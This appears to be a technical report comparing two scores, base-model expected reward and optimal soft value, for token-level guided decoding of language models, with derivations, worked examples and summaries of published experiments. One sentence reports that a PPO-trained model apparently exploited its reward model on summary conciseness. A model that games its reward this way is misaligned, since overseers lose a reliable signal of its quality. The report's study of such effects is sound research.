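# Expected reward under the base model versus the optimal soft value as the score for token-level guidance

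## Steering a language model token by token, and two scores that can do it

Token-level guidance steers a language model while it generates text, without retraining it. The model supplies probabilities for the next token, a separate function scores each candidate, and the sampler draws from a distribution that combines the two. Because the model's weights don't change, an operator can turn the steering up, down or off for each request. The other common way to steer a frozen model is to generate several complete responses and keep the one with the highest reward, which uses compute on responses that are then discarded.

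Token-level methods share a common form. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes it as the model's log-probability plus a weighted score, and notes that the methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate that score. One definition is the average reward the model would earn if it continued without guidance from the candidate token. Another is the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward, which follows mathematically from penalizing drift from the original model.

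### How a response gets written and rewarded

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands of words and word fragments. Given the text so far, the network computes a number, called a logit, for each token. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to sum to one turns them into probabilities. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws an end-of-sequence token or the response reaches a length limit. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) call this ancestral sampling in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so drawing token by token is equivalent to drawing a complete response at once.

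The frozen model is called the base model, or reference policy, and is written π_ref. A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to what comes next. A prefix is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and a continuation is the rest of the response.

A reward r is a number assigned to a finished response. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the two usual sources. For mathematics and code, a program can compare the answer with a known correct one and return 1 or 0. For open-ended chat, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses that people have compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards.

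In both cases the reward arrives once, at the end, but steering has to happen before then. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a single final reward as usual when training on a reward model. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward this way too, and gives every token zero except the end-of-sequence token, which gets r.

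A reward model can be run directly on unfinished text, but its scores can be unreliable there if it was trained in the ordinary way. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested this with reward models trained on seven base models, measuring how often they gave the higher score to whichever of two responses people had preferred. Accuracy was 84% to 94% with the full responses, but 48% to 60% with only the first half of each, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training uses only the output at the last token, so it leaves the earlier outputs unconstrained. Adding training terms that push every intermediate output towards the final reward raised half-response accuracy to as much as 88.9%, though the smaller models gained less. When a response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the retrained model's score dropped sharply at that token,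 while the ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout the response.

The retrained score is a forecast of the final reward. Nikulkov notes that this expectation depends on both the prefix and the policy that generates the continuation, so a promising prefix is worth less if a weak model completes it. Both scores compared here use the base model as the continuation policy, but they summarise the distribution of rewards over its continuations differently.

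Using a test of finished text to guide the choice of each token predates the current methods. In *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) started with a yes-or-no test on complete sentences, such as whether all the required keywords appear. They trained a small network on the base model's own samples to predict the chance that any given prefix would lead to a sentence that passes. During sampling, they multiplied each token's probability by the chance of passing after that token, divided by the chance before it.

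### The sampling rule and the price of drift

For a numerical reward the usual rule has an exponential in it. Write s for a prefix and sz for the same prefix with token z added. Then the guided policy samples

π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) × exp(λ × score(sz)),

where ∝ means "proportional to": after multiplying, the sampler rescales the results to sum to one. The guidance strength λ sets how hard the score pushes. At λ = 0 the base model comes back unchanged. At λ = 2, a token whose score is half a point higher than a rival's gains a factor of e, about 2.72, in its odds against that rival. Scoring the entire vocabulary at every step would be slow, so practical versions such as the one in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) score only the handful of tokens that the base model already rates most likely.

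Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy which maximises only reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A learned reward is also accurate only on text resembling what the base model writes, so a policy that drifts far enough from the base model can get high scores for poor text.

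The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a steered policy π it is the average, over responses y that π itself generates, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) ].

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 for identical distributions. Changing an even choice between two tokens to a 90:10 choice gives a divergence of 0.37 nats from the original distribution, and making one token certain gives 0.69 nats.

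Putting reward and drift together gives the objective that most of this literature shares: maximise E_π[r(y)] − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ π_ref). The factor 1/λ is the price of a nat in units of reward, often written β. Strong guidance means cheap drift. The best policy has a known form,

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(λ r(y)),

so each complete response keeps its base probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof of a few lines. For any policy π, the objective equals a constant minus (1/λ) KL(π ‖ π*), and since a divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, π* wins and wins alone. The formula is a good deal older than language models. Dymetman traces it through statistical physics and through control theory of the 2000s, and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered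 it.

Sampling directly from π* is impractical, as *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) observes, because the rescaling constant is a sum over every response the model could write. We can instead hope to find a token score that reproduces π* one step at a time.

### Two summaries of the same continuations

Suppose the base model finished the response from prefix s thousands of times, and someone recorded the reward of each finished text. The base value is the plain average of those rewards:

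V(s) = E[ r(y) | s ], with y completed by π_ref.

The soft value exponentiates each reward first, averages, and then undoes the exponential:

V_λ(s) = (1/λ) log E[ exp(λ r(y)) | s ], with y completed by π_ref.

Base-value guidance uses V(sz) as the score in the sampling rule, and soft-value guidance uses V_λ(sz). With the exact soft value, the token-by-token rule generates responses distributed exactly as π*, because summing π* over all responses that begin with a given prefix leaves the exponential average that defines V_λ. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this result for language models, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same factorisation. With the base value, the rule generally produces a different distribution.

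Zhou and colleagues show that the soft value is also the highest expected reward attainable from that prefix, minus the KL penalty for steering the rest of the response. The base value is the expected reward if steering stops at that prefix. A sampler that uses base values therefore scores each token as if no later token will be guided, even though it guides those too.

### A choice between two tokens

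Suppose that after some prefix, the base model writes token A or token B with equal probability. A always leads to a reward of 0.5. B leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the next token. Both A and B have a base value of 0.5, so base-value guidance leaves them equally likely at any strength.

When λ = 2, the soft value of A is still 0.50, since every continuation earns the same reward. The soft value of B is ½ log((e² + e⁰)/2) = ½ log 4.19, or about 0.72. Multiplying the difference of 0.217 by λ and exponentiating gives a factor of about 1.54 in favor of B, so the optimal policy writes B about 61% of the time and A about 39%.

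The extra 0.22 that B earns comes from the token after it. At λ = 2 the guided policy reaches the good ending 88% of the time instead of 50%. That yields an average reward of 0.88 at a KL cost worth 0.16, which leaves 0.72. Following both policies through to the end of the response gives these figures:

| | Reward | Base model | Base-value guidance, λ = 2 | Optimal policy, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
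| Probability of A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Probability of B, good ending | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Probability of B, bad ending | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Reward minus KL/λ | | 0.500 | 0.608 | 0.620 |

Base-value guidance gets most of the available gain because it steers the ending perfectly well once B is written, but it does not capture the reason to write B in the first place. A smaller λ does not account for the shortfall either, since the best policy that drifts only 0.16 nats earns an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.69 for base-value guidance. The loss is small in this toy case, which has only one bad decision.

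The example assumes that all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. If B's reward depended instead on a coin that someone else tossed after the text was complete, no later token could change the odds, and B would be worth only 0.5. The assumption holds for text generation with a fixed reward function, because adding a token to a prefix has only one possible result.

### When the two scores agree

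B's soft value came out above its base value because of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The exponential is convex, so E[exp(λr)] is at least exp(λE[r]), and taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives V_λ(s) ≥ V(s) for every prefix. Equality holds only when all the continuations earn the same reward, as they do after A. An identity in Dymetman gives the exact gap, which is 1/λ times the KL divergence between the optimal policy's continuations and the base model's, this time averaged over what the base model writes. For B that divergence is 0.43 nats, and the gap is half of that, the 0.22 above.

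The gap also depends on λ. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the soft value as moving from the average reward under weak guidance to the maximum reward under strong guidance. B's soft value rises from 0.5 when λ is near 0 to 0.72 at λ = 2 and 0.93 at λ = 10, and it approaches 1 as λ grows further.

The two values can differ without changing the output. Adding a constant c to every candidate token's score multiplies each probability by the same factor, exp(λc), which the rescaling removes. Rafailov and colleagues prove the same result for whole responses, showing that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount fixed by the prompt. So if A had also led to a coin flip between 1 and 0, both candidates would have had a soft value of 0.72 and a base value of 0.5, and the two kinds of guidance would have sampled the next token from the same distribution.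 They disagree only where the gap between the two values is larger for some candidates than for others, which usually means that some tokens lead to more varied rewards.

The same cancellation explains why some papers refer to a token's advantage, which is the base value after the token minus the base value before it. Subtracting the earlier value lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, so guidance by advantage is the same method as guidance by base value.

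### A warning about symbols

Similar-looking formulas from different papers in this area often mean different things. Mudgal and colleagues write V* for the base value, although a star usually marks an optimum. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use V* for the soft value, which is the optimal value with the KL penalty included.

Notation for the strength parameter is even less consistent. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight on the KL penalty, so λ = 1/β, while Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, multiply the score by β, so λ = β. Welleck and colleagues use β in both senses within one section of their survey, following the papers they describe. The letter η is the penalty weight in Zhou and colleagues and the strength in Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for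 KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses λ itself for the penalty weight. The quickest way to check a symbol's meaning is to let it grow very large. If the policy returns to the base model, the symbol is a penalty weight, and this report's λ is its inverse.

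## The case for the base model's expected reward

Base-value guidance addresses a narrower problem than the one π* solves. At each prefix, it chooses the next token on the assumption that the frozen base model will write everything after it. Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, solves this problem exactly. When its solution is applied at every token, the expected reward is at least as high as the base model's. Because the score is an average reward over samples from a fixed model, a network can learn it by ordinary regression.

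### An objective for one token

At a prefix s, the expected advantage of a policy π is the average rise in base value when π picks the next token:

A(s; π) = E_{z∼π}[V(sz)] − V(s).

For the base model this is zero, because V(s) is already the average of V(sz) over the tokens that the base model might write. A policy has to depart from the base model to gain anything, and Mudgal and colleagues charge for the departure with the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions:

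J(s; π) = λ A(s; π) − KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)).

Their Theorem 2.1 shows that the unique maximiser of J is base-value guidance, the distribution q(z|s) ∝ π_ref(z|s) exp(λ V(sz)). The proof moves the advantage inside the logarithm of the KL term, which turns J into a constant minus KL(π ‖ q), so J is largest when π equals q. Dymetman's identity uses the same step for whole responses, while here it is applied to a single token.

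Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either of two tokens, with base values of 0.7 and 0.5, so V(s) is 0.6. At λ = 2, guidance raises the probability of the better token to 60%. The advantage term is then 0.0395 and the divergence is 0.0196 nats, so J is 0.0199, compared with 0 for the base model. Writing the better token every time would raise the advantage term to 0.2, but it would also raise the divergence to 0.69 nats, and J would fall to −0.49.

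Mudgal and colleagues remark that this token-level objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective that the usual training methods optimize. The theorem establishes that base-value guidance is optimal for J.

### Why guidance earns at least the base model's reward

The improvement guarantee rests on the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002 and which Han and colleagues use in their own derivation. Write s₀ for the prompt, s₁ for the prompt plus one token, and so on up to the finished response s_T. The base value of a finished response is just its reward, so for any response

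r(y) − V(s₀) = Σ_t [V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)],

since all the intermediate values cancel. Now average both sides over the responses that π writes. Given the prefix s_t, the average of each bracket is the expected advantage A(s_t; π), and therefore

E_π[r(y)] − V(s₀) = E_π[ Σ_t A(s_t; π) ].

V(s₀) is the base model's expected reward on the prompt. If the expected advantage is non-negative at every prefix that π can reach, the right-hand side is non-negative, so π's expected reward is at least as high as the base model's.

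Base-value guidance meets this condition at every λ. It maximises J, and the base model scores J = 0, so the guided policy must have λA(s) ≥ KL at each prefix. Each nat of drift therefore buys at least 1/λ of reward. The per-token divergences, averaged over the responses that π writes, sum to the divergence for the whole response, which gives

E_π[r(y)] − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ V(s₀).

So base-value guidance also scores higher than the base model on the whole-response measure, although it does not maximise that measure. The earlier choice between tokens A and B is an example.

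The lemma depends only on the sign of the expected advantage, so it also covers other samplers. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* proves the same guarantee for a rule that deletes every token with a base value below a threshold and keeps the base model's proportions among the rest. The guarantee holds because deleting the lowest-valued tokens cannot lower the average value. It also holds for a sampler that steers only at some prefixes, since the expected advantage is zero wherever the sampler leaves the base model unchanged.

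The guarantee concerns the average reward on a prompt, and it assumes exact base values. If a learned scorer can be wrong by up to ε at any prefix, the expected advantage can fall short by up to 2ε per token. With an ε of 0.001, the shortfall over a 500-token response could reach a full point of reward in the worst case. That would take a very unlikely combination of errors, but a biased scorer can lead to poor token choices at many points in a long response.

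### Two ways to train the scorer

Computing V(sz) exactly would mean averaging over every possible continuation, so Mudgal and colleagues train a network, the prefix scorer, to estimate it. They train it in two ways.

CD-FUDGE takes its name from FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein that steered generation with a classifier of unfinished text. In CD-FUDGE, the base model writes a response, the reward function scores it, and that reward is the training target for every prefix of the response. The target for a single prefix is noisy, since a good opening sometimes gets a bad ending. But squared-error regression learns the average of its targets, which is the base value if the base model wrote the responses. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss equals, on average, the gradient that the true base values would give. Under standard regularity conditions, stochastic gradient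 descent therefore converges to the same scorer as it would if trained on the true base values.

CD-Q relies on V(s) being the average of V(sz) over possible next tokens z, weighted by the base model's probabilities. At an unfinished prefix, the training target is this average, computed from the scorer's own current predictions. The reward enters only at the end-of-sequence token, and training propagates it back to earlier prefixes. This is called a Bellman target, after the dynamic programming equation that relates a state's value to the values of its successors. The training responses can come from any source because the average uses the base model's probabilities, but training then requires access to the base model.

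Both methods estimate the same quantity, but CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier when Mudgal and colleagues used the two scorers to predict the length of finished responses. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a small probe to read expected reward from a model's hidden states, gives another reason to prefer targets built from the next step. A probe that regresses directly on the final reward can rely on fixed features of the question, whereas next-step targets force its predictions to be consistent from one token to the next.

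### Learning the value of a model that stays still

Han and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method independently, and their argument for it begins with the problems of proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the most common algorithm for training language models on a reward. PPO is an actor-critic method, which trains the language model (the actor) together with a critic that estimates the actor's expected reward. Every update to the actor changes what the critic has to estimate, and errors in the critic lead to bad updates to the actor. Limiting drift from the original model makes the optimisation harder still. Han and colleagues conjecture that the circular dependence between actor and critic is why PPO often does worse than sampling many responses and keeping the best.

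Value Augmented Sampling collects responses from the frozen base model once, learns that model's expected reward, and never updates the policy, so the value it estimates doesn't change during training. The method is based on the premise that the pretrained model needs only a small change, in which case there is no need to alternate between improving a policy and re-estimating its value.

The premise matters because token-level guidance keeps steering after each choice, so the base value approximates the optimal soft value well only if later steering barely changes what gets written. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a case that does not need the premise, in which a search commits to one prefix and returns a single completion drawn from it. The Bayes-optimal score for the prefix is then the expected reward under the model that writes the completion. Han and colleagues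 also present their rule as the solution to the whole-response problem, but the example of tokens A and B showed that it generally isn't.

To score the whole vocabulary quickly, Han and colleagues tried a network that outputs values for all 32,000 tokens in a single pass. Rare tokens appeared too seldom in the training data to get reliable values, and the variants they tried never matched the slower method of appending each candidate to the prefix and scoring the result. So they kept the slower method but used it only on the k tokens most likely under the base model, and gave every other token the average score of those k.

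Performance dropped considerably when the remaining tokens got no score instead of that average. In a test on concise summaries at λ = 5, scoring 10 or 20 tokens worked better than scoring 100 or 200, perhaps because a small k keeps the output closer to the base model. The shortcut weakens the improvement guarantee, since an unscored token may be worth much less than the average it receives.

### One scorer for any strength and any mix of rewards

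The base value is easy to check. Han and colleagues cut responses off partway, had the base model complete each one ten times, and compared the average reward of the completions with the scorer's estimate. Increasing the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples lowered the mean squared error from 0.852 to 0.676, and the more accurate estimates raised the guided model's reward from 0.287 to 0.411.

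The definition of V does not depend on λ, so one scorer works for every guidance strength, whereas PPO would need a new training run for each. Han and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward for short answers. As they increased λ, the average number of words fell steadily. With a reward for formality, increasing λ moved the same model from jokes and emojis to technical prose.

Expectations are also linear, so if V₁ and V₂ are the base values for rewards r₁ and r₂, then the base value for a·r₁ + b·r₂ is a·V₁ + b·V₂. Someone who has trained one scorer for helpfulness and another for brevity can mix them in any proportion without further training. Soft values don't combine this way, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials does not split into a sum.

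Han and colleagues used this to steer summaries towards being supported by the source article, covering its main ideas and being concise, with equal weight on each. The combined scorers did better than both PPO trained on the sum of the three rewards and averaging the weights of three separately trained models. PPO alternated between the objectives during training and ended up neglecting one.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

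Mudgal and colleagues tested controlled decoding on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, and built the prefix scorer from the same model. Some tests used the token-level rule. Others used block selection, in which the base model generates K alternative blocks of M tokens, the scorer picks the best one, and the process repeats from there. Block selection is similar to best-of-K, which keeps the best of K complete responses, but it makes a choice after each block.

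Their comparisons include three methods that retrain the model: PPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) and its variant IPO. They measured how much reward, or how high a win rate against the base model, each method reached at a given KL divergence.

| Task | Token-level guidance | Block selection |
|---|---|---|
| Longer replies on Reddit | Better trade-off than DPO and IPO | CD-Q with K = 6 about equal to best-of-50 |
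| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Little gain over the retrained models | Substantial gain, but short of best-of-K |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Not tested | CD-Q better than IPO, but short of best-of-K |
| Better dialogue without longer replies | Not tested | CD-FUDGE kept length steady, at some cost in win rate |

The length test is the cleanest because the reward is a simple function of the number of tokens, so the guided model can't exploit errors in a learned reward. Token-level guidance worked with both scorers in this test. In block selection, CD-FUDGE did much worse than CD-Q, and Mudgal and colleagues suspect this is because its predictions are noisier.

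On dialogue, both scorers agreed with human preferences on only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training signal. This may partly explain why token-level guidance gained so little, although the same scorers gave good results when choosing between blocks. Smaller blocks generally gave worse trade-offs. A block gives the scorer more text to evaluate, and block selection uses only the ranking of the scores. Its success therefore supports using the base value to rank prefixes more than it supports the exponential sampling rule.

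The scorers also worked with other models without retraining. When Mudgal and colleagues swapped in two other PaLM 2 models, CD-Q matched best-of-K on both length and dialogue. The scores still estimated expected reward under the original base model, which was no longer generating the text, so the improvement guarantee did not strictly apply.

All of Han and colleagues' experiments used token-level guidance, mostly on LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters. For summarisation, GPT-4 compared pairs of summaries on each of the three qualities. Averaged over the three, Value Augmented Sampling won 75.0% of comparisons against the unguided model, 60.1% against PPO and 59.7% against FUDGE. It won 49.1% against best-of-128 while using at most a sixth of the computation. On conciseness, PPO reached a higher reward, but GPT-4 judged its summaries worse, which suggests that PPO had exploited the reward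 model.

On multi-turn dialogue from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Value Augmented Sampling beat DPO in 55% of comparisons and again roughly matched best-of-128. The comparison with PPO is less informative here because PPO remained unstable on this task across three codebases and more than 20 hyperparameter settings.

Guidance also hurt performance less than DPO did on medical multiple-choice questions, which were unrelated to the dialogue training. The unguided model scored 33.8%, Value Augmented Sampling 31.1%, and DPO 25.9%, with the last two tuned to the same dialogue win rate.

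Han and colleagues also steered GPT-3.5, whose weights they could not access, using the five most likely next tokens that OpenAI's interface returned. At each step, they chose the token with the highest combined score instead of sampling. A value network with 1 billion parameters raised GPT-3.5's success rate on a home-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt included an example, and from 17.4% to 27.9% when it didn't.

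Token-level guidance barely helped in one set of dialogue experiments and matched best-of-128 in the other. The experiments used different base models, value networks and training targets, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Scorer quality is a plausible cause, since Han and colleagues found a link between scorer accuracy and reward.

### What the value models of 2026 average

Newer systems still train on expected reward, but they don't always average over the base model's own continuations. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* does use that average, with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 otherwise, so the base value is the base model's probability of completing the response safely.

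Besides the improvement guarantee, this definition limits how often a response that will turn out safe can receive a low value partway through. The limit holds because, while the base model writes, the expected next value always equals the current one. If p is the model's chance of a safe response to the prompt, the fraction of safe responses whose value ever falls below a threshold c is at most c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.9, that is at most 11% for a threshold of 0.5 and 2.8% for a threshold of 0.2. An operator can thus choose c to limit how many safe responses the filter disturbs. Learned values may not obey the bound exactly, so the method sets their threshold using held-out safe responses.

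The same work includes token-level guidance as a baseline. At λ = 0.2, the guidance raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 90.5% on one dataset, from 76% to 79.5% on another and from 86% to 88.5% on a third. The threshold filter reached 92.5% or more on all three. The guidance was very weak, however, because with rewards of 0 and 1, a λ of 0.2 changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22.

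Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, build on controlled decoding and train the value function on responses from the base model, but they change the reward. They argue that a KL penalty lets the base model's biases persist, and show that the best bounded reward for overcoming them gives 0 to responses below a threshold and a fixed maximum to those above it. Apart from ties, the expected reward under the base model is then that maximum times the probability that its response scores above the threshold.

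*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to the original to steer models for robots and self-driving cars that write out their reasoning before acting. The value model is trained on the frozen model's own reasoning, but only for scenes where its samples contradicted each other, and without samples that a judge model found ambiguous, so the value is an average over a filtered set. The sampler also uses the log-odds of success as its score instead of the probability. At the strength of 15 used for driving, a token that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 has its odds of being sampled multiplied by about 440. With the probability itself as the score, the factor would be 4.5.

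Karnik and colleagues applied this steering only at prefixes that the value model flagged as unreliable. On 730 held-out samples from a driving model, it raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, compared with 85.9% for best-of-4 at a similar running time. It corrected 76% of the incorrect samples but made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect. Better reasoning led to fewer collisions in difficult driving simulations, but a robot arm whose reasoning improved by a similar amount was no better at its tasks.

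*KARL* (2026), a system that trains agents to search for and use information, applies a value model differently. The value model learns from the trained agent's own attempts to predict success, so its prediction is an average over the model that the search steers. At each step, the search takes the highest-scoring of several candidate continuations, without reweighting individual tokens. KARL runs several such searches and combines their answers. This changes a prefix's value because, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* points out, when a search pools several completions, the value of adding another depends on the ones already collected.

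*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* uses the same sampling formula, but its value model does not estimate the base value. The value model is trained on responses from existing datasets, so the rewards reflect whoever wrote those responses. The paper also criticises regression on the final reward for giving every prefix of a response the same target, and reports that value models trained this way tend to give nearly uniform scores. It instead requires only that the scores along a response average to the reward.

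That change raised the average reward of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on a test of helpfulness from 3.13 with ordinary regression to 5.53 with the new loss. Without guidance, the average was 1.81. But many patterns of token scores have the same average, so the new loss does not determine the expected reward at any particular prefix. The criticism of ordinary regression is also weaker when the base model writes the training responses, because the noisy targets then average to the base value, as Mudgal and colleagues proved.

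## The case for the optimal soft value

Base-value guidance is optimal for an objective that covers one token at a time. Choosing the whole-response objective determines the token scores, because they follow from π* by the rules of probability.

### From whole responses to single tokens

Start with the optimal policy, including the constant Z that makes its probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z.

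Here Z is the average of exp(λ r(y)) over the base model's responses to the prompt. The probability that π* begins its response with prefix s is the total probability of all the responses that begin that way. Each of them has a base probability of π_ref(s) times the probability of its continuation, so π_ref(s) comes out of the sum as a common factor:

π*(s) = π_ref(s) × E[exp(λ r(y)) | s] / Z = π_ref(s) exp(λ V_λ(s)) / Z.

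The second equality is the definition of the soft value. The chance of writing token z after s is then the probability of the longer prefix divided by that of the shorter one:

π*(z | s) = π*(sz) / π*(s) = π_ref(z | s) exp(λ [V_λ(sz) − V_λ(s)]).

Z cancels, and normalization removes V_λ(s) because it is the same for every candidate token. The result is soft-value guidance, which therefore gives π* exactly. The only other scores that give π* are those that differ from the soft value by the same constant for every candidate at a prefix.

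For the earlier choice between tokens A and B at λ = 2, Z is (2.72 + 4.19)/2 ≈ 3.46. The prefix formula gives B a probability of 0.5 × 4.19 / 3.46 ≈ 0.61, the same as before.

The prefix formula can also be solved for the soft value. Since Z equals exp(λ V_λ(s₀)) for prompt s₀, the log-ratio of π*(s) to π_ref(s), divided by λ, is V_λ(s) − V_λ(s₀). Anyone with a tuned model and its untuned version can therefore compute soft values from their probabilities without sampling continuations. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small pair of models this way to guide a search through a larger model's responses. It drops the constant V_λ(s₀), which is harmless because every prefix for a given prompt shares it. But the values describe how the small model would continue, so even a perfectly tuned pair gives exact soft values only for the small model.

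### Working backwards from the end

Reinforcement learning reaches the same score from the other direction. Suppose we know the best attainable reward, net of the KL penalty, for every one-token extension of s. The best next-token distribution at s then maximises

E_{z∼π}[V_λ(sz)] − (1/λ) KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)).

This is the one-token problem that Mudgal and colleagues solved, with the soft value in place of the base value. The solution has the same exponential form, and the maximum is

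V_λ(s) = (1/λ) log Σ_z π_ref(z|s) exp(λ V_λ(sz)).

This is the soft Bellman equation, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to Ziebart and colleagues (2008). "Soft" refers to the log of an average of exponentials, which acts as a smoothed maximum. For a finished response, V_λ equals the reward, so in principle one could compute every value by working backward from finished responses.

Written like this, the soft value looks much harder to learn than the base value, since each value depends on later ones through a nonlinear function. Multiplying by λ and exponentiating both sides changes the picture:

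exp(λ V_λ(s)) = Σ_z π_ref(z|s) exp(λ V_λ(sz)).

Exponentiating the soft value cancels the logarithm in its recursive definition, so exp(λ V_λ(s)) is the average of the same quantity after one more token from the base model. Applying this equation repeatedly until every branch reaches a finished response gives an average over the base model's complete continuations, exp(λ V_λ(s)) = E[exp(λ r(y)) | s], which has no recursion. Zhou and colleagues credit this result to a 2018 paper by Piché and colleagues and to two 2024 papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise.

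### Why base-model samples are enough

The soft value is the best that any policy can attain from a prefix, but computing it doesn't require the optimal policy. It depends on E[exp(λ r(y)) | s], an expectation under the base model, which can be estimated by sampling continuations from the base model, grading them, and averaging the exponentials. In *Universal Reasoner*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) state the optimal token rule but set it aside as "impractical since it requires knowledge of the optimal policy". They instead use reinforcement learning to train a small model whose log-probabilities are added to the frozen model's. They prove that if the combined policy becomes optimal, the small model's log-probabilities equal λ times the optimal token score, for a version of the reward that has the same optimal policy. Their method may well have practical advantages, but the reason they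 give for needing it is mistaken.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, present this as a key advantage of the KL penalty. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step under the best policy depends on how that policy would continue, so a learner has to work out both together. With the penalty, samples from the frozen model are enough to estimate the value. Han and colleagues defended the base value partly because it stays fixed throughout training. The soft value at a given λ also stays fixed, since it too is computed from the frozen model.

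A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, where an ordinary reward model scores only the result. An earlier method, Math-Shepherd, labels a step with the share of sampled completions that reach the correct answer, which is an estimate of the base value. Zhang and colleagues kept the sampling and changed the average. They drew 15 solutions to each problem in two mathematics datasets, had the same model complete the solution 16 times from every step, and labelled the step with the soft value of the 16 grades. They did this with two models of 7 billion parameters, using λ = 2 for one and λ = 10 for the other, and collected about 1.5 million step labels from each. These are the labels that some possible results would produce:

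| Correct completions out of 16 | Base value | Soft value, λ = 2 | Soft value, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the reward is 0 or 1, the base value is the chance of success p, and the soft value is (1/λ) log(1 + p(e^λ − 1)). Anyone with a base-value scorer can use this formula to convert its output to the soft value. Because the soft value rises with p, the two scores rank prefixes identically, but they space them differently. At λ = 2, guidance multiplies the odds of choosing a token with 12 successes over one with 4 by 2.23 under the soft value and by 2.72 under the base value. With graded rewards, no such conversion exists, because prefixes with equal average rewards can have different soft values, as A and B do.

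Zhang and colleagues mostly use their model to choose among finished solutions, scoring each by its lowest-scoring step. Because soft and ordinary values give the same ranking, using exact values of either kind as labels would lead to the same choice every time. Any gain in selection therefore has to come from how the reward model learns the labels, and is little evidence of which target is better for steering tokens.

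They also derive a mirror image of the formula for continuations that the optimal policy writes:

V_λ(s) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λ r(y)) | s], with y completed by π*.

This is a soft minimum. The optimal policy already favours good endings, so the average must give bad endings more weight to reach the same value. After token B, both versions give 0.72. If someone trains a scorer on samples from a model that is improving, the right way to average them shifts gradually from the soft maximum to the soft minimum. Using samples from the frozen base model avoids this shift.

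### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

Q♯, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, trains a network to predict the distribution of rewards that the base model would earn from a given prefix. The soft value then follows by arithmetic. Training goes in rounds:

1. Build a guided policy from the current network, using the soft values that its predictions imply.
2. Pick a random position in the response. The guided policy writes up to that position, and the base model writes everything after it.
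3. Grade the finished response, and store the reward with every prefix from the switch onwards.
4. After a batch of such responses, retrain the network on all the data collected so far, and return to the first step.

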